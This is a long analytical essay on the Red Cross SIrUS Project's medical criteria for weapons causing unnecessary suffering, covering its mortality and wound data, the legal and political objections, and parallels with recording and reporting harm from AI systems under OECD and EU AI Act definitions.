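The mortality criterion gives a number to the old prohibition on weapons that make death inevitable. The experts counted field and hospital deaths separately because some injuries, especially burns, kill people days or weeks later. They set the field limit at 25%, a little above the 18% to 22% in the military records.

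The large-wound criterion is meant for weapons, such as exploding bullets and dum-dum bullets, that cause terrible wounds without targeting a particular part of the body. A laboratory can test ammunition against this criterion without waiting for casualties. The Swiss government had already proposed a method for measuring a bullet's potential to cause large wounds.

The treatment criterion is based on the view that an untreatable injury causes more suffering. For example, even the best eye hospital cannot repair a retina damaged by a laser. A weapon that fails the criterion today might pass after a medical advance. The report also criticized governments for spending far more on developing weapons than on treating the wounded or recording what weapons do to them.

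The report applied the criteria to existing weapons as follows:

| Weapon | Criteria that apply | Criteria that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets | High mortality, large wounds | |
| Dum-dum bullets | Large wounds | High mortality |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Specific harm | High mortality, no treatment |
| Blinding lasers | Specific harm, no treatment | |
| Buried anti-personnel mines | Specific harm, high mortality, large wounds | |
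| Burning weapons | High mortality | Specific harm |
| Nuclear weapons | Specific harm, high mortality, no treatment | |

Every weapon that states had already banned meets at least one criterion, but this is weak evidence that the criteria work, because the experts knew about the bans when they wrote the criteria. They also excluded buried mines from their definition of the effects of conventional weapons, while the ICRC was campaigning against those mines. The database sorted injuries into fragment wounds, bullet wounds, burns and mine injuries. It had no separate figures for exploding bullets and no category for chemical weapons or lasers, so the table's rows for those weapons depend on knowledge of how they work.

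Still, the baseline did improve one argument against blinding lasers. Their supporters had said it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Coupland replied that rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they wound. On that figure, most soldiers blinded by a laser would have survived a rifle wound, so blindness is not simply a merciful alternative to death.

A missile powerful enough to destroy a tank will often kill the crew, so it appears to meet the mortality criterion. The report exempted anti-tank and anti-ship weapons because armies need them to stop tanks and ships. This exemption added military need to a method designed to work without it, but only for the mortality criterion. A weapon that gave a tank crew epileptic convulsions would still meet the specific harm criterion.

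The other difficult kind was a hypothetical chemical agent that would leave a person unconscious or unmotivated for a short time and do no lasting damage. The report conceded that it was arguable whether the specific-harm and treatment criteria applied to such an agent. It gave other reasons for caution, including that armies would use the agent alongside ordinary weapons, so people it had disabled would be easier to kill. It also noted that the difference between a drug and a poison is the dose, which nobody can control on a battlefield.

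### What the figures can support

As worded, the large-wound criterion has no threshold for how many grade 3 wounds are too many. Ordinary weapons cause some of these wounds. In the 1997 report, 262 of 3,157 patients with fragment wounds (8.3%) and 509 of 5,138 with bullet wounds (9.9%) had a grade 3 wound. Read literally, the criterion would therefore class ordinary rifles as causing unnecessary suffering. The accompanying explanation shows that the experts intended a limit of 10%, as in Coupland's earlier proposals.

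Even a 10% limit is close to the figure for bullets, and their true rate could be above it. The report gives 95% confidence intervals of 9.1% to 10.7% for bullets and 7.3% to 9.3% for fragments. Coupland chose this measure in 1996 partly because fragments and bullets gave such similar results, 8.6% and 9.0%. With more patients the gap widened to 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than chance would easily explain, so it is harder to give a single rate for conventional weapons.

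The report's figures for hospital deaths cover patients who arrived within 24 hours of being wounded. It gives no confidence intervals for these percentages, so the intervals in the last column are this text's own calculation from the counts:

| Cause of injury | Patients | Deaths | Hospital mortality | 95% interval (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 2,926 | 118 | 4.0% | 3.3% to 4.7% |
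| Bullets | 2,706 | 124 | 4.6% | 3.8% to 5.4% |
| Burns | 102 | 19 | 18.6% | 11% to 26% |
| All mines | 3,028 | 121 | 4.0% | 3.3% to 4.7% |
| Mines causing amputation (included in all mines) | 890 | 55 | 6.2% | 4.6% to 7.8% |

The four main groups total 8,762 patients, but the published table's title gives 8,672, apparently with two digits swapped. The error does not affect the percentages.

Burns are clearly above the 5% limit, even with only 102 patients. But Coupland's 1996 article defines this group as people with burns from any cause, so the figure describes how dangerous burns are in a basic hospital, not the effects of a particular weapon such as a flame-thrower.

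The results for bullets and amputating mines are less clear. Both intervals include 5%, so we can't tell from these figures whether the mines are above the limit or rifle bullets are below it. The classification also depends heavily on exactly where the limit is set. In the 1996 data, 121 of 2,432 bullet patients had died in hospital, just under 5%, and one more death would have put ordinary bullets over the limit that the experts adopted the following year.

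The choice of patients also makes buried mines look worse. Coupland could not tell from the records who had stepped on a buried mine, so he used amputation as a sign of it. Bullet patients, by contrast, were included whether their wounds were slight or severe. Selecting the worst injuries from any weapon would tend to raise its death rate. Mine patients who did not lose a limb had a hospital mortality of only about 3%. Still, amputation is a reasonable sign of a buried mine, which is built to destroy a foot. The evidence on disability, operations and blood is also much stronger than the evidence on deaths.

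### Deaths outside the hospital and differences in care

Coupland thought that fewer than 10% of the casualties in these wars reached a Red Cross hospital. The rule he was trying to define exists mainly to protect soldiers, but at least 35% of the patients in his 1996 analysis were women, boys under 16 or men of 50 and over. To avoid accusations that the ICRC was gathering military information, the hospitals never asked patients whether they were fighters, so he could not give separate figures for soldiers.

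Hospital records can miss deaths that a household survey would count. *Prevalence, causes and outcomes of war-related civilian injuries in Ethiopia’s war-torn Tigray* reports that 105 of the 240 injured people in its household survey, or 43.8%, had died. Bullets caused about two-thirds of the injuries whose cause the survey recorded. The results list only death and disability as outcomes, so people who recovered fully may be missing and the true share of deaths may be lower. It is still likely to be far above the 4% or 5% that the Red Cross recorded among bullet and fragment patients who reached its hospitals.

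The quality and speed of medical care can also change a weapon's apparent effects. Suppose a weapon wounds 100 soldiers. Twenty die in the field and 4 of the other 80 die in hospital, so field mortality is 20% and hospital mortality is 5%. If a blocked road delays the ambulances and those four soldiers die on the way, the total number of deaths stays the same, but field mortality rises to 24% and hospital mortality falls to zero.

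The Red Cross figures may contain an example of such a change. The 1997 table has 274 more bullet patients than the 1996 table but only three more deaths. If the later table extends the earlier one, about 1% of the added patients died, compared with 5% of the earlier ones. Differences in care, in the distance to hospital or in which patients survived the journey are more plausible explanations than a sudden change in bullet design.

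Coupland addressed part of this problem by arguing that the advanced treatment a rich country might provide could not excuse a weapon, since few of the weapon's victims would receive it. The hospitals offered basic surgery without specialists, which was often still better than the care otherwise available in countries at war. Coupland's 1996 limit for hospital deaths specified a basic, non-specialist hospital, but the 1997 criterion did not, so a reviewer could have chosen figures from a better or worse hospital.

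Field mortality is also hard to measure. Giannou and Baldan compare two official American reports on the Second World War. The Surgeon General counted 724,000 wounded and 228,000 battle deaths, a fatality rate of 23.9%. The Adjutant General counted 593,000 wounded and 235,000 deaths, a rate of 28.4%. The second rate is higher mainly because that report left out the lightly wounded. Both totals include people who died later of their wounds, so they can't be compared directly with field mortality. But the two rates differ by 4.5 percentage points for the same army in the same war, which is more than the three-point margin between the top of Coupland's field baseline and his 25% limit.

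### From observed harm to foreseeable harm

The project drew its baseline from observed harm, using figures from people already wounded by weapons. It tested new weapons by their foreseeable effects, because a state should complete its weapons review before soldiers use the weapon. The ICRC's film *The SIrUS project* (1998) presented the well-documented effects of conventional weapons as a yardstick for deciding what is *not* superfluous injury. Reviewers would predict a new weapon's effects and compare them with that yardstick.

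The mortality criterion is probably the hardest of the four to apply to a weapon that no army has used, even though it looks the most exact. Nobody can measure in a laboratory whether 4% or 6% of patients will die in a field hospital. A laboratory can, however, estimate the size of a bullet wound by firing into a material that behaves like muscle. And if engineers build a laser to damage the retina, doctors can say in advance that it will cause blindness they cannot cure.

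An AI regulator could combine the two kinds of evidence in a similar way, by recording the harm that existing systems cause and comparing a new system's predicted effects with it. It would also need to know which harms were missing from the records. Hospital records leave out people who died on the way, and complaints to a chatbot company would similarly leave out users who were unable to complain or didn't realise that the chatbot had harmed them.

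Using current weapons as the baseline also treats the suffering they already cause as the accepted level, however severe. Coupland acknowledged that his figures reflected a death rate that military and political leaders had come to accept. The 1997 report did not call any weapon acceptable or unacceptable, and it warned that the project would fail if people rejected the criteria for falling short of total disarmament.

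### The 1999 restatement and the doctors' endorsements

In May 1999 the ICRC brought together military and civilian doctors and government experts on the law of war to discuss the criteria. After this meeting and separate talks with governments, it revised the project's proposals and presented them to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in Geneva that autumn.

The SIrUS Project started from data on weapons that injure people with explosions or projectiles, without targeting a specific part of the body. These weapons had caused a field mortality of no more than 22% and a hospital mortality of no more than 5%. Fewer than 10% of those who reached hospital had grade 3 wounds, and established methods could treat most of the injuries. The ICRC acknowledged that chance and the way soldiers use a weapon also affect how badly it wounds a particular person, but argued that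 figures from many conflicts already reflected these factors.

The ICRC then listed effects that had been uncommon in the wars of the previous fifty years, including diseases not caused by physical wounds, disabilities specific to a weapon, almost inevitable death in the field, high hospital mortality and injuries without a proven treatment. This list largely repeated the four criteria but left out the percentages for mortality. A reviewer would know that 5% was the top of the normal range for hospital deaths, but would have to judge how far above 5% counted as "high".

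A more important change concerned what happened when a weapon had one of these effects. Under the 1997 proposal, meeting a single criterion was enough to show that a weapon caused superfluous injury. Under the 1999 version, states would go through three steps:

1. establish whether the weapon's design would cause any of the listed effects;
2. if so, weigh those effects against the weapon's military utility;
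3. determine whether other lawful means without such effects could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

An unusual injury was now a reason for further inquiry, and the state could still defend the weapon, in steps similar to those in an American disparate-impact case. The new version was closer to the treaty rule, but it brought back the judgment that the medical criteria were supposed to replace, because nobody can determine from hospital records how much military advantage justifies a given injury. The ICRC also asked states to work towards a shared understanding of the standards for weapons reviews and to be more open about their procedures and findings.

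Doctors supported the project more readily than governments did. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Weapons of Warfare and Their Relation to Life and Health* (1996) had already backed efforts to find objective measures of what weapons do. The association's *Resolution on The SIrUS Project* (1998) congratulated the ICRC and called on national medical associations to endorse the work. By April 1999, 13 national associations and 16 other medical institutions had endorsed the study as valid and recommended that reviewers use its findings.

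The association qualified its resolution by insisting that, from a medical point of view, no injury or suffering from a weapon is acceptable, even if others call it "necessary". Doctors could therefore help identify the worst weapons without approving of the rest. The association rescinded and archived the resolution in October 2008.

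## Why governments did not adopt the medical criteria

The ICRC presented its revised proposals at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which met in Geneva from 31 October to 6 November 1999. States party to the Geneva Conventions take part in the conference alongside the Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, so governments could have endorsed the medical approach there. Instead they endorsed weapons reviews in general. The conference's plan of action, as quoted by the ICRC, encouraged states to set up procedures for checking whether their weapons are lawful, and to exchange information about those procedures where possible. According to McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, the plan also encouraged states to engage with the SIrUS Project for help, but states did not have to use the project's figures.

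In January 2000 the ICRC published a new document on the project and weapons reviews. A year later it invited government experts to discuss the document in Jongny-sur-Vevey, Switzerland. Daoust's *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (2001) names 20 states that took part, including China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes none of the countries where Red Cross hospitals had treated the patients in the database.

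The experts met from 29 to 31 January 2001. Daoust and colleagues, who include Coupland himself, report that the experts did not broadly accept the project's specific proposals, although all acknowledged the importance of reviewing weapons. McClelland recalls both medical and legal criticism, but says the experts generally welcomed the project for drawing attention to weapons reviews and to the scientific evidence that reviewers should consider.

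### Military necessity

McClelland reviewed land equipment for the British armed forces, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He reports that the legal objection caused the greatest unease. The criteria measured injuries but left out the military need for the weapon, so they provided "only half the equation". Meyrowitz had identified the same difficulty in the word "superfluous".

Parks (2010), a lawyer at the US Defense Department, gives a historical example in *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition*. By 1910 several armies had replaced their round-nosed rifle bullets with pointed ones. Germany's new bullet left the barrel at about 880 metres per second instead of 640, and its range rose from about 2.5 kilometres to 3.5. At short distances, pointed bullets were also more likely to turn sideways in the body and break up, causing worse wounds. According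 to Parks, governments concluded that the gain in range and accuracy outweighed the extra injury. A reviewer with only hospital records would have seen the worse wounds but not the improvement in range and accuracy.

The ICRC had already partly met this objection. In the 1999 version, it asked states to weigh a weapon's effects against its military utility and to look for less harmful alternatives. The experts at Jongny-sur-Vevey worked from the January 2000 document, which followed that revision, but McClelland describes only the original four criteria. His criticism of the 1997 report is fair, but it appears out of date for the later version.

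Still, the revision gave states no method for weighing medical harm against military utility. Suppose a new shell raises hospital mortality from 5% to 8% and lets an army capture a position with half as many attacks. Hospital records could confirm the first figure and military exercises might support the second, but neither would show how many deaths an avoided attack is worth. The state that wants the shell would make that judgment, usually in secret. Reviewers in two rival countries could in principle have reached the same verdict on a weapon under the 1997 criteria, but adding military utility made such agreement much less likely.

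Lawyers disagree about whether the rule requires weighing. Ruys (2012), in *The XM25 Individual Airburst Weapon System*, contrasts two scholars. Stefan Oeter compares the foreseeable suffering with the military advantage, while Yoram Dinstein writes that proportionality "has nothing to do with injury or suffering sustained by combatants". If Dinstein is right, the ICRC's search for a less harmful alternative fits the rule better than its weighing of effects against utility, because the International Court of Justice defined unnecessary suffering as harm beyond what is unavoidable.

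The legal criticism had reached the defence press before the experts met. McClelland recommends A. Koch's article "Should war be hell?" (*Jane's Defence Weekly*, May 2000) as a good summary of it. Donna Verchio called the project "well-intentioned, but unnecessary and superfluous" in the title of her 2001 article in the *Air Force Law Review*.

### Wounds in hospital and in the laboratory

Medical critics at the meeting used the project's own data to object to the Red Cross wound classification. McClelland gives no details, but one obvious objection was that ordinary rifle bullets, the standard ammunition of every army represented there, came close to the proposed limits.

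That weakness affects the two criteria that depend on a wound score or a death rate, but not the other two, which cover specific harm and treatment.

Laboratory tests raise a different problem, because the tester must choose a substitute for human flesh. As a bullet passes through the body, the surrounding tissue stretches away from it and then mostly springs back. Gelatine behaves similarly, but soap keeps its stretched shape, so the same bullet leaves a larger visible cavity in soap. Parks accuses the ICRC of using soap to exaggerate wounds in a 2008 publication on wound ballistics. The stretching shown in soap is real and can injure less elastic organs, but a reader who mistakes the whole cavity for the wound will overestimate the damage.

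A similar disagreement arose over the Raufoss round, a Norwegian bullet that weighs about 43.5 grammes and contains an explosive. It can pierce light armour and explode inside the target, and snipers often use it. The ICRC fired the round into soap and concluded that it would often explode inside a human body, which is what the 1868 Declaration was meant to prevent. According to Ruys, critics replied that the ICRC had fired from only 100 metres, which did not match the bullet's intended use, and that its soap was denser than flesh.

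In 2001 the ICRC urged states to suspend production and export of such bullets until they had adapted them. That December, governments held a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty to which the blinding-laser ban belongs. They took note of the ICRC's report and invited states to consider it. By 2006 the ICRC was still confident in its findings, but it acknowledged that some states had drawn different conclusions from their own tests. It proposed no further action by the conference.

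The United States agreed in 2001 that there was no valid military requirement for a bullet designed to explode on impact with the human body. It later objected to a broader ban because it read the wording as also covering bullets that were designed for use against vehicles but happened to explode in a person. Governments had already made the same distinction between design and effect in the laser ban.

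### Existing weapons as the baseline

The project's baseline made its reasoning partly circular, since the only reason to accept the suffering common weapons caused was that the weapons were common.

Among the patients whose records the project used to calculate hospital deaths, mines had injured more people than bullets had. If common use were enough to make an injury normal, mine injuries would have qualified at least as well as bullet wounds. The experts had good humanitarian reasons for leaving buried mines out of the baseline, but leaving them out meant that they were not relying on common use alone.

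The ICRC's critics also treated common use as evidence of what is acceptable. Parks defends pointed bullets partly by arguing that almost every army used them and hardly any government protested. He rejects a German military manual's broad definition of forbidden bullets because it would have outlawed nearly all twentieth-century rifle ammunition. Governments make customary law partly through their own conduct, so they are unlikely to accept a reading of it that condemns what most of them do.

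A baseline that follows current practice can also drift upwards. If the usual field mortality is 20% and reviewers tolerate five percentage points more, a weapon that kills 24% of casualties would pass. Once most armies had adopted it, the usual rate would approach 24%, and a weapon that kills 28% would pass. The ICRC guarded against this by using figures from the previous fifty years of war. But a fixed figure needs its own justification, and the death rate in earlier wars is a weak one.

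### When a worse wound protects bystanders

In March 2001 the British law professor Christopher Greenwood, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, spoke about small-arms ammunition at a Swiss workshop on wound ballistics. In the passages that Parks quotes, Greenwood imagines a weapon that injures combatants more seriously than the alternatives but endangers civilians less because it is more precise. He argues that suffering inflicted to protect civilians cannot be called unnecessary. The same argument applies to any standard that counts only injuries to combatants.

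Expanding bullets show how such a conflict can arise. An ordinary rifle bullet may pass through a hostage-taker and hit the hostage behind him. An expanding bullet is more likely to stop in the first body, which Parks says is why police and counter-terrorist units have a use for it. The same expansion makes the wound larger. The large-wound criterion would count the hostage-taker's injury but not the injury the hostage avoided.

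The 1999 version could accommodate this argument if reviewers treated the protection of civilians as part of a weapon's utility. They would still need evidence, because an army could describe almost any cruel weapon as precise. The Red Cross database could not provide that evidence because it did not separate fighters from civilians. Greenwood himself said that the conflict would not arise in all, or even most, types of combat.

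Parks also considers the number of wounds. The British version of the standard NATO rifle bullet has a thicker jacket than other versions, so it usually passes through the body without breaking up. Each wound is less severe, but Parks says that a British soldier may have to shoot an enemy ten or more times before the enemy stops being a threat. This effect could show up in hospital records, which describe patients who may each have several wounds, but not in a laboratory test on a single bullet.

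### The authority of the Red Cross

Parks also argued that the ICRC should not judge weapons. Speaking to an arms-industry conference in a personal capacity, he described it as a private Swiss corporation whose mandate covers war victims such as prisoners and the wounded. He said weapons are a matter for governments, because they negotiate the treaties, fight the wars and answer for breaches. He accused the ICRC of using "effects-based" arguments to pursue a political agenda, and of criticising Western rifles while staying silent about the improvised bombs of al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

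The ICRC had taken on a more public role. According to Carnahan's *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, its May 1995 statement on blinding lasers was the first in which it publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as illegal. It had already organised two expert conferences on conventional weapons in the 1970s, as McClelland notes. In 2006 the ICRC defended its work on weapons reviews, including the SIrUS Project, as part of its task of preparing developments in humanitarian law. That task did not extend to imposing rules, and the ICRC had asked governments to adopt its criteria.

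The complaint about improvised bombs does not show bias in the criteria themselves. A home-made bomb that explodes under a person's foot would meet the same criteria as a factory-made mine, no matter who buried it.

Parks then attributed self-interested motives to two governments that had proposed limits on bullets. He claimed that Sweden acted in the late 1970s out of opposition to the Vietnam War and to delay a NATO competition until its own rifle was ready. He claimed that Switzerland wanted to keep a costly new firing range at Thun open after the Cold War. Parks inferred these motives largely from timing and commercial interest. His own side had interests too, since he worked for a department that buys ammunition and was addressing people who sell it. None of these motives would help a surgeon judge whether a particular bullet causes excessive wounds.

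The argument about mandate reflected a more serious concern that governments could be bound by rules they had never signed. A state can stay out of a new treaty, but customary law generally binds every state. If the ICRC's reading of the unnecessary-suffering rule had prevailed, it could have restricted weapons that governments already owned. Parks accused the ICRC of trying to break governments' historic monopoly on making international law. He was criticizing its later study of customary law, but governments had the same reason to be wary of medical criteria in 2001.

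### What survived in the 2006 guide

The ICRC followed the Jongny-sur-Vevey meeting with its guide to weapons reviews. Kathleen Lawand was the main author, Coupland contributed, and government experts from ten countries commented on the drafts. The guide turned the four criteria into questions:

| Criterion in 1997 | Corresponding questions in 2006 |
|---|---|
| Specific disease, abnormal state, disability or disfigurement | Would the weapon cause an injury, disability or disfigurement specific to its design? For unusual weapons, would it cause lasting changes to victims' psychology or physiology? |
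| Field mortality above 25% or hospital mortality above 5% | What is the likely death rate? For unusual weapons, how many victims would die in the field, and would many die later in hospital? |
| Grade 3 wounds | How large a wound would the weapon cause in its intended use? |
| No well-recognised and proven treatment | For unusual weapons, would health workers recognise the effects, and could a reasonably equipped medical facility treat them? |

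The ICRC guide drops the numbers and the wound grades, and instead has a reviewer weigh all the answers together against the weapon's military purpose. It keeps the idea of a baseline, because its additional questions apply only to weapons that injure by means other than explosions or projectiles, or whose effects differ in kind or amount from those of existing lawful weapons. But it does not specify how large a difference should count, so two reviewers with the same data may disagree about whether to ask the additional questions.

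The experts in 2001 had favoured a test of familiarity. Their meeting's report called for particularly rigorous reviews of weapons that cause unfamiliar effects, and it listed explosions, projectiles and burns as familiar. Coupland and his co-authors disagreed about burns. A year later Daoust and colleagues still grouped incendiary weapons with lasers, as weapons whose effects differ fundamentally from those of bullets and shells. Burns are deadly even though doctors know them well. In the Red Cross figures, nearly one burn patient in five had died in hospital.

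Governments accepted the test of familiarity more readily. In December 2003 the next International Conference agreed by consensus that weapons reviews should be rigorous and draw on several disciplines, including medicine. It also encouraged particular scrutiny of weapons whose health effects are unfamiliar to medical staff. Canada and Denmark pledged to examine their procedures.

Governments were willing to consider medical evidence when they reviewed weapons, but not to let it decide whether a weapon was legal. A US Air Force instruction of 1994, two years before the project began, already required reviewers to have information on the expected injuries, including medical data where available.

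### The mine and cluster-munition treaties

In September 1997, the month the SIrUS report appeared, governments meeting in Oslo adopted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A 2008 treaty banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Evidence of harm helped produce both bans, but neither treaty uses a medical threshold. The mine treaty covers mines designed to explode when a person steps on, touches or comes near them, a definition an inspector can apply by examining the fuse.

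The evidence that drove these treaties mainly concerned civilians. Maresca (2002), in *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, reports that an estimated 10% to 20% of the small bombs in cluster munitions failed to explode as intended. The bombs could cover 100,000 square metres or more, so an inaccurate strike might hit a large civilian area. Unexploded bombs could also kill people long after the fighting had ended, and a farmer killed in a field years later attracts much more public sympathy than a soldier wounded in battle by a legal rifle.

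Governments considered several remedies before they chose a ban. At the 2001 review conference, Switzerland proposed that 98% of the small bombs should either explode as intended or destroy themselves. If a strike released 5,000, the Swiss standard would leave about 100 unexploded, compared with 500 to 1,000 at the estimated failure rates. The ICRC proposed a ban on using them against military targets in populated areas. At an expert meeting in Montreux, later summarised by the ICRC (2007), participants discussed the weapons' military role, possible alternatives, technical improvements and the law. The debate therefore included military necessity, the missing half of McClelland's equation.

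The numbers in the 2008 treaty describe the weapon itself. The treaty exempts a munition with fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb weighs more than four kilogrammes, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate it if it fails. Evidence about injuries helped persuade governments to act, but the rule they wrote covers physical features that anyone can check before the weapon hurts someone. The St Petersburg Declaration had worked in the same way.

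Supporters of both bans also benefited from negotiating outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where adding a protocol requires consensus and a single opponent can block it. But this let the states most attached to the weapons stay away, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. The ICRC cites 6,279 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 2024, 86% of them civilians. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which shows that governments can reopen the question of military need even after accepting a ban.

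### Would better measurements have been enough?

The fate of another Swiss proposal suggests that better measurements would not have been enough. Before the 2001 review conference, Switzerland called for a limit on the energy that a small-calibre bullet may deposit in the body. A laboratory could have measured this energy without hospital records, so most of the medical objections to the SIrUS Project did not apply. The proposal still did not reach formal negotiations because, according to Maresca, several states were not yet familiar enough with the subject. The conference encouraged only informal work on it.

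This is an imperfect test of how much politics mattered. The Swiss limit had the same legal weakness as the 1997 criteria, since it restricted an effect regardless of what the bullet was needed for. Even so, governments seem unlikely to have accepted a more complete version if it had ruled out ammunition that their soldiers already carried. When they created the International Criminal Court in 1998, they made it a crime to use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but only weapons that were already under a comprehensive prohibition and listed in an annex. This kept the decision about each weapon with governments, and the annex still did not exist when the ICRC published its guide eight years later.

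The faults in the method were easier to fix. The project could, for instance, have set its limits further from the results for ordinary rifles. It would then have had to leave some weapons near the limits undecided, but the figures would have supported its remaining judgments more strongly.

A national regulator can impose a standard on AI companies without their consent, which the ICRC could not do to states. The same difficulty would arise if several countries tried to agree on one standard, particularly if it counted against a product that one of them considered strategically important.

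The objections from McClelland and Greenwood apply more directly to AI. A regulator that counted only the patients whom a medical chatbot had harmed would miss those it had helped. The regulator would also have to consider people who do not use the product. If a driverless car brakes hard to avoid a cyclist and bruises its passenger, a record of passenger injuries would count against the car, although it may have saved the cyclist's life.

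## Data on AI harm: what is recorded and what is missing

Staff in the Red Cross hospitals filled in the same form for every wounded patient who left or died. No comparable form exists for people harmed by AI systems. Journalists, regulators, device manufacturers and AI companies each hold some of the information, but they collect it for different purposes and define harm differently.

The SIrUS Project also had an easier question to answer, because Coupland's criteria concerned people who were already wounded. He did not need to know how many bullets armies had fired. Someone judging an AI system usually wants to know how often its use leads to harm, which also requires data on how much it is used.

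### What a record would contain

Suppose the health insurer's advice line tells a man with chest pain to wait until morning, and he has a heart attack overnight. A useful record of the case might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case definition | A caller suffered serious harm after following the line's advice |
| Severity | Heart attack, nine days in hospital, lasting heart damage |
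| System and version | Release 4.2 of the advice line, the language model beneath it, and the insurer's instructions to the model as of 3 March |
| Circumstances | The caller was 58, described chest pain and did not mention his diabetes |
| Exposure | 31,000 calls to release 4.2 that month, 900 of them about chest pain |

Recording the version matters more for software than for weapons, because a developer can replace a model overnight and keep the product's name, while an army may use the same rifle for decades. If the record includes only the name "the advice line", nobody can tell later whether the insurer has already fixed the fault.

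The choice of exposure also affects the harm rate. One serious injury in 31,000 calls sounds rare, while one in 900 calls about chest pain sounds much worse. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether the line should handle chest pain.

No single party could complete this record. The hospital knows about the heart attack but may never learn that the patient called an advice line. The insurer has a record of the call but doesn't know what happened to the caller. The developer knows which model was running but may not have access to the hospital's or the insurer's records.

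### Incidents, hazards and serious incidents

Anyone keeping such records must first decide which events to include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed a common vocabulary in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and a hazard as one in which the harm is only potential. Each has more severe grades, up to an "AI disaster". According to the definition quoted by the trade association techUK, a serious hazard "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster.

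The EU AI Act defines only the serious incident. Its wording in Article 3(49) is close to the OECD's, but the two differ on rights:

| Type of harm | OECD incident | OECD serious incident | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm | Death or serious harm | Death or serious harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
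| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Serious violation or breach | Breach of EU-law duties meant to protect fundamental rights |
| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to any of these | Serious harm to property or the environment |

If the man's daughter had ignored the advice line and driven him to hospital in time, the OECD would call the event a hazard. It would not be a serious incident under the European definition, even though the advice was just as wrong. Near misses like this are probably much more common than cases where the patient has a heart attack at home, so counting them would reveal the fault sooner. But they are harder to define, since almost any wrong answer could plausibly hurt someone.

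The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad criticism from industry that the Act leaves many terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is meant to make them more precise. Under the draft, serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, or a psychological disease that keeps someone from significant daily activities. Serious harm to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price, though the main test is whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose.

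The draft would have companies report breaches of fundamental rights only when they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, although the Act itself does not require a breach to be serious. A recruitment system that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity would qualify, but one person's unfair rejection probably would not, unless it led investigators to a wider pattern. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive large numbers of reports that need no action.

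These rules sort events only into reportable and non-reportable, which is less informative about severity than the three grades surgeons use for wounds. A broken arm that needs a night in hospital and a permanent brain injury both count as serious harm to health. The Act's reporting deadlines provide a crude severity grade. Providers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries.

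*Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a 2023 framework by Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies harm in more detail. It separates tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damaged property, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. These categories make it possible to compare events of the same kind, but not to rank a privacy breach against a broken leg.

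### Collections built from news reports

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that it held more than 1,200 incidents and near misses by October 2025, 279 of them added since the start of that year. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find news articles about AI incidents and hazards and to group those that describe the same event. The monitor can cover more articles than human editors could read, but it depends on what journalists choose to publish.

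Hoffmann acknowledges this bias. Reporters prefer striking events and subjects people already argue about, so the database probably contains too many fake celebrity videos and too few cases in which an ordinary system worked as intended and still hurt someone. Entries can also range in size from a single injury to many related cases that a journalist combined in one story. An app that made fake nude pictures of 5,000 women could therefore appear as one incident.

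These limitations weaken two of Hoffmann's conclusions. The first is that the surge in recorded incidents suggests current prevention methods may be falling short. They may be, but the surge could also reflect that people used AI far more in 2025 than in 2020, and that newspapers wrote about it far more. The second is that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with how capable a model is. The many cases involving simple, single-purpose systems show that such systems can do harm. But the database does not record how often people used each kind of system, so it cannot show which kind is riskier per use.

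The collection is better suited to studying how harm happens. Hoffmann and her colleagues studied more than 200 incidents in depth and found six routes to harm. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse by users, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which comes from using a system in a particular setting, even if it works correctly. The researchers then checked these categories on a random sample of 200 incidents, because they had not chosen the original cases at random.

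Sorting cases this way requires judging intent, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a company wanted a harmful result, neglected an obvious danger or was surprised. Where evidence was lacking, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional. This is fair to individual companies, but it makes the totals unsuitable for estimating how much AI harm is deliberate. A count of injuries would not depend on that assumption.

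### Reporting duties in the European Union

Mandatory reporting could correct some of the bias in press coverage, because companies would have to disclose dull incidents as well as dramatic ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI.

The European Union has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and for the most capable general-purpose models. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whom it binds today, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk in July 2026 without postponing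 Article 73 itself. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products such as lifts.

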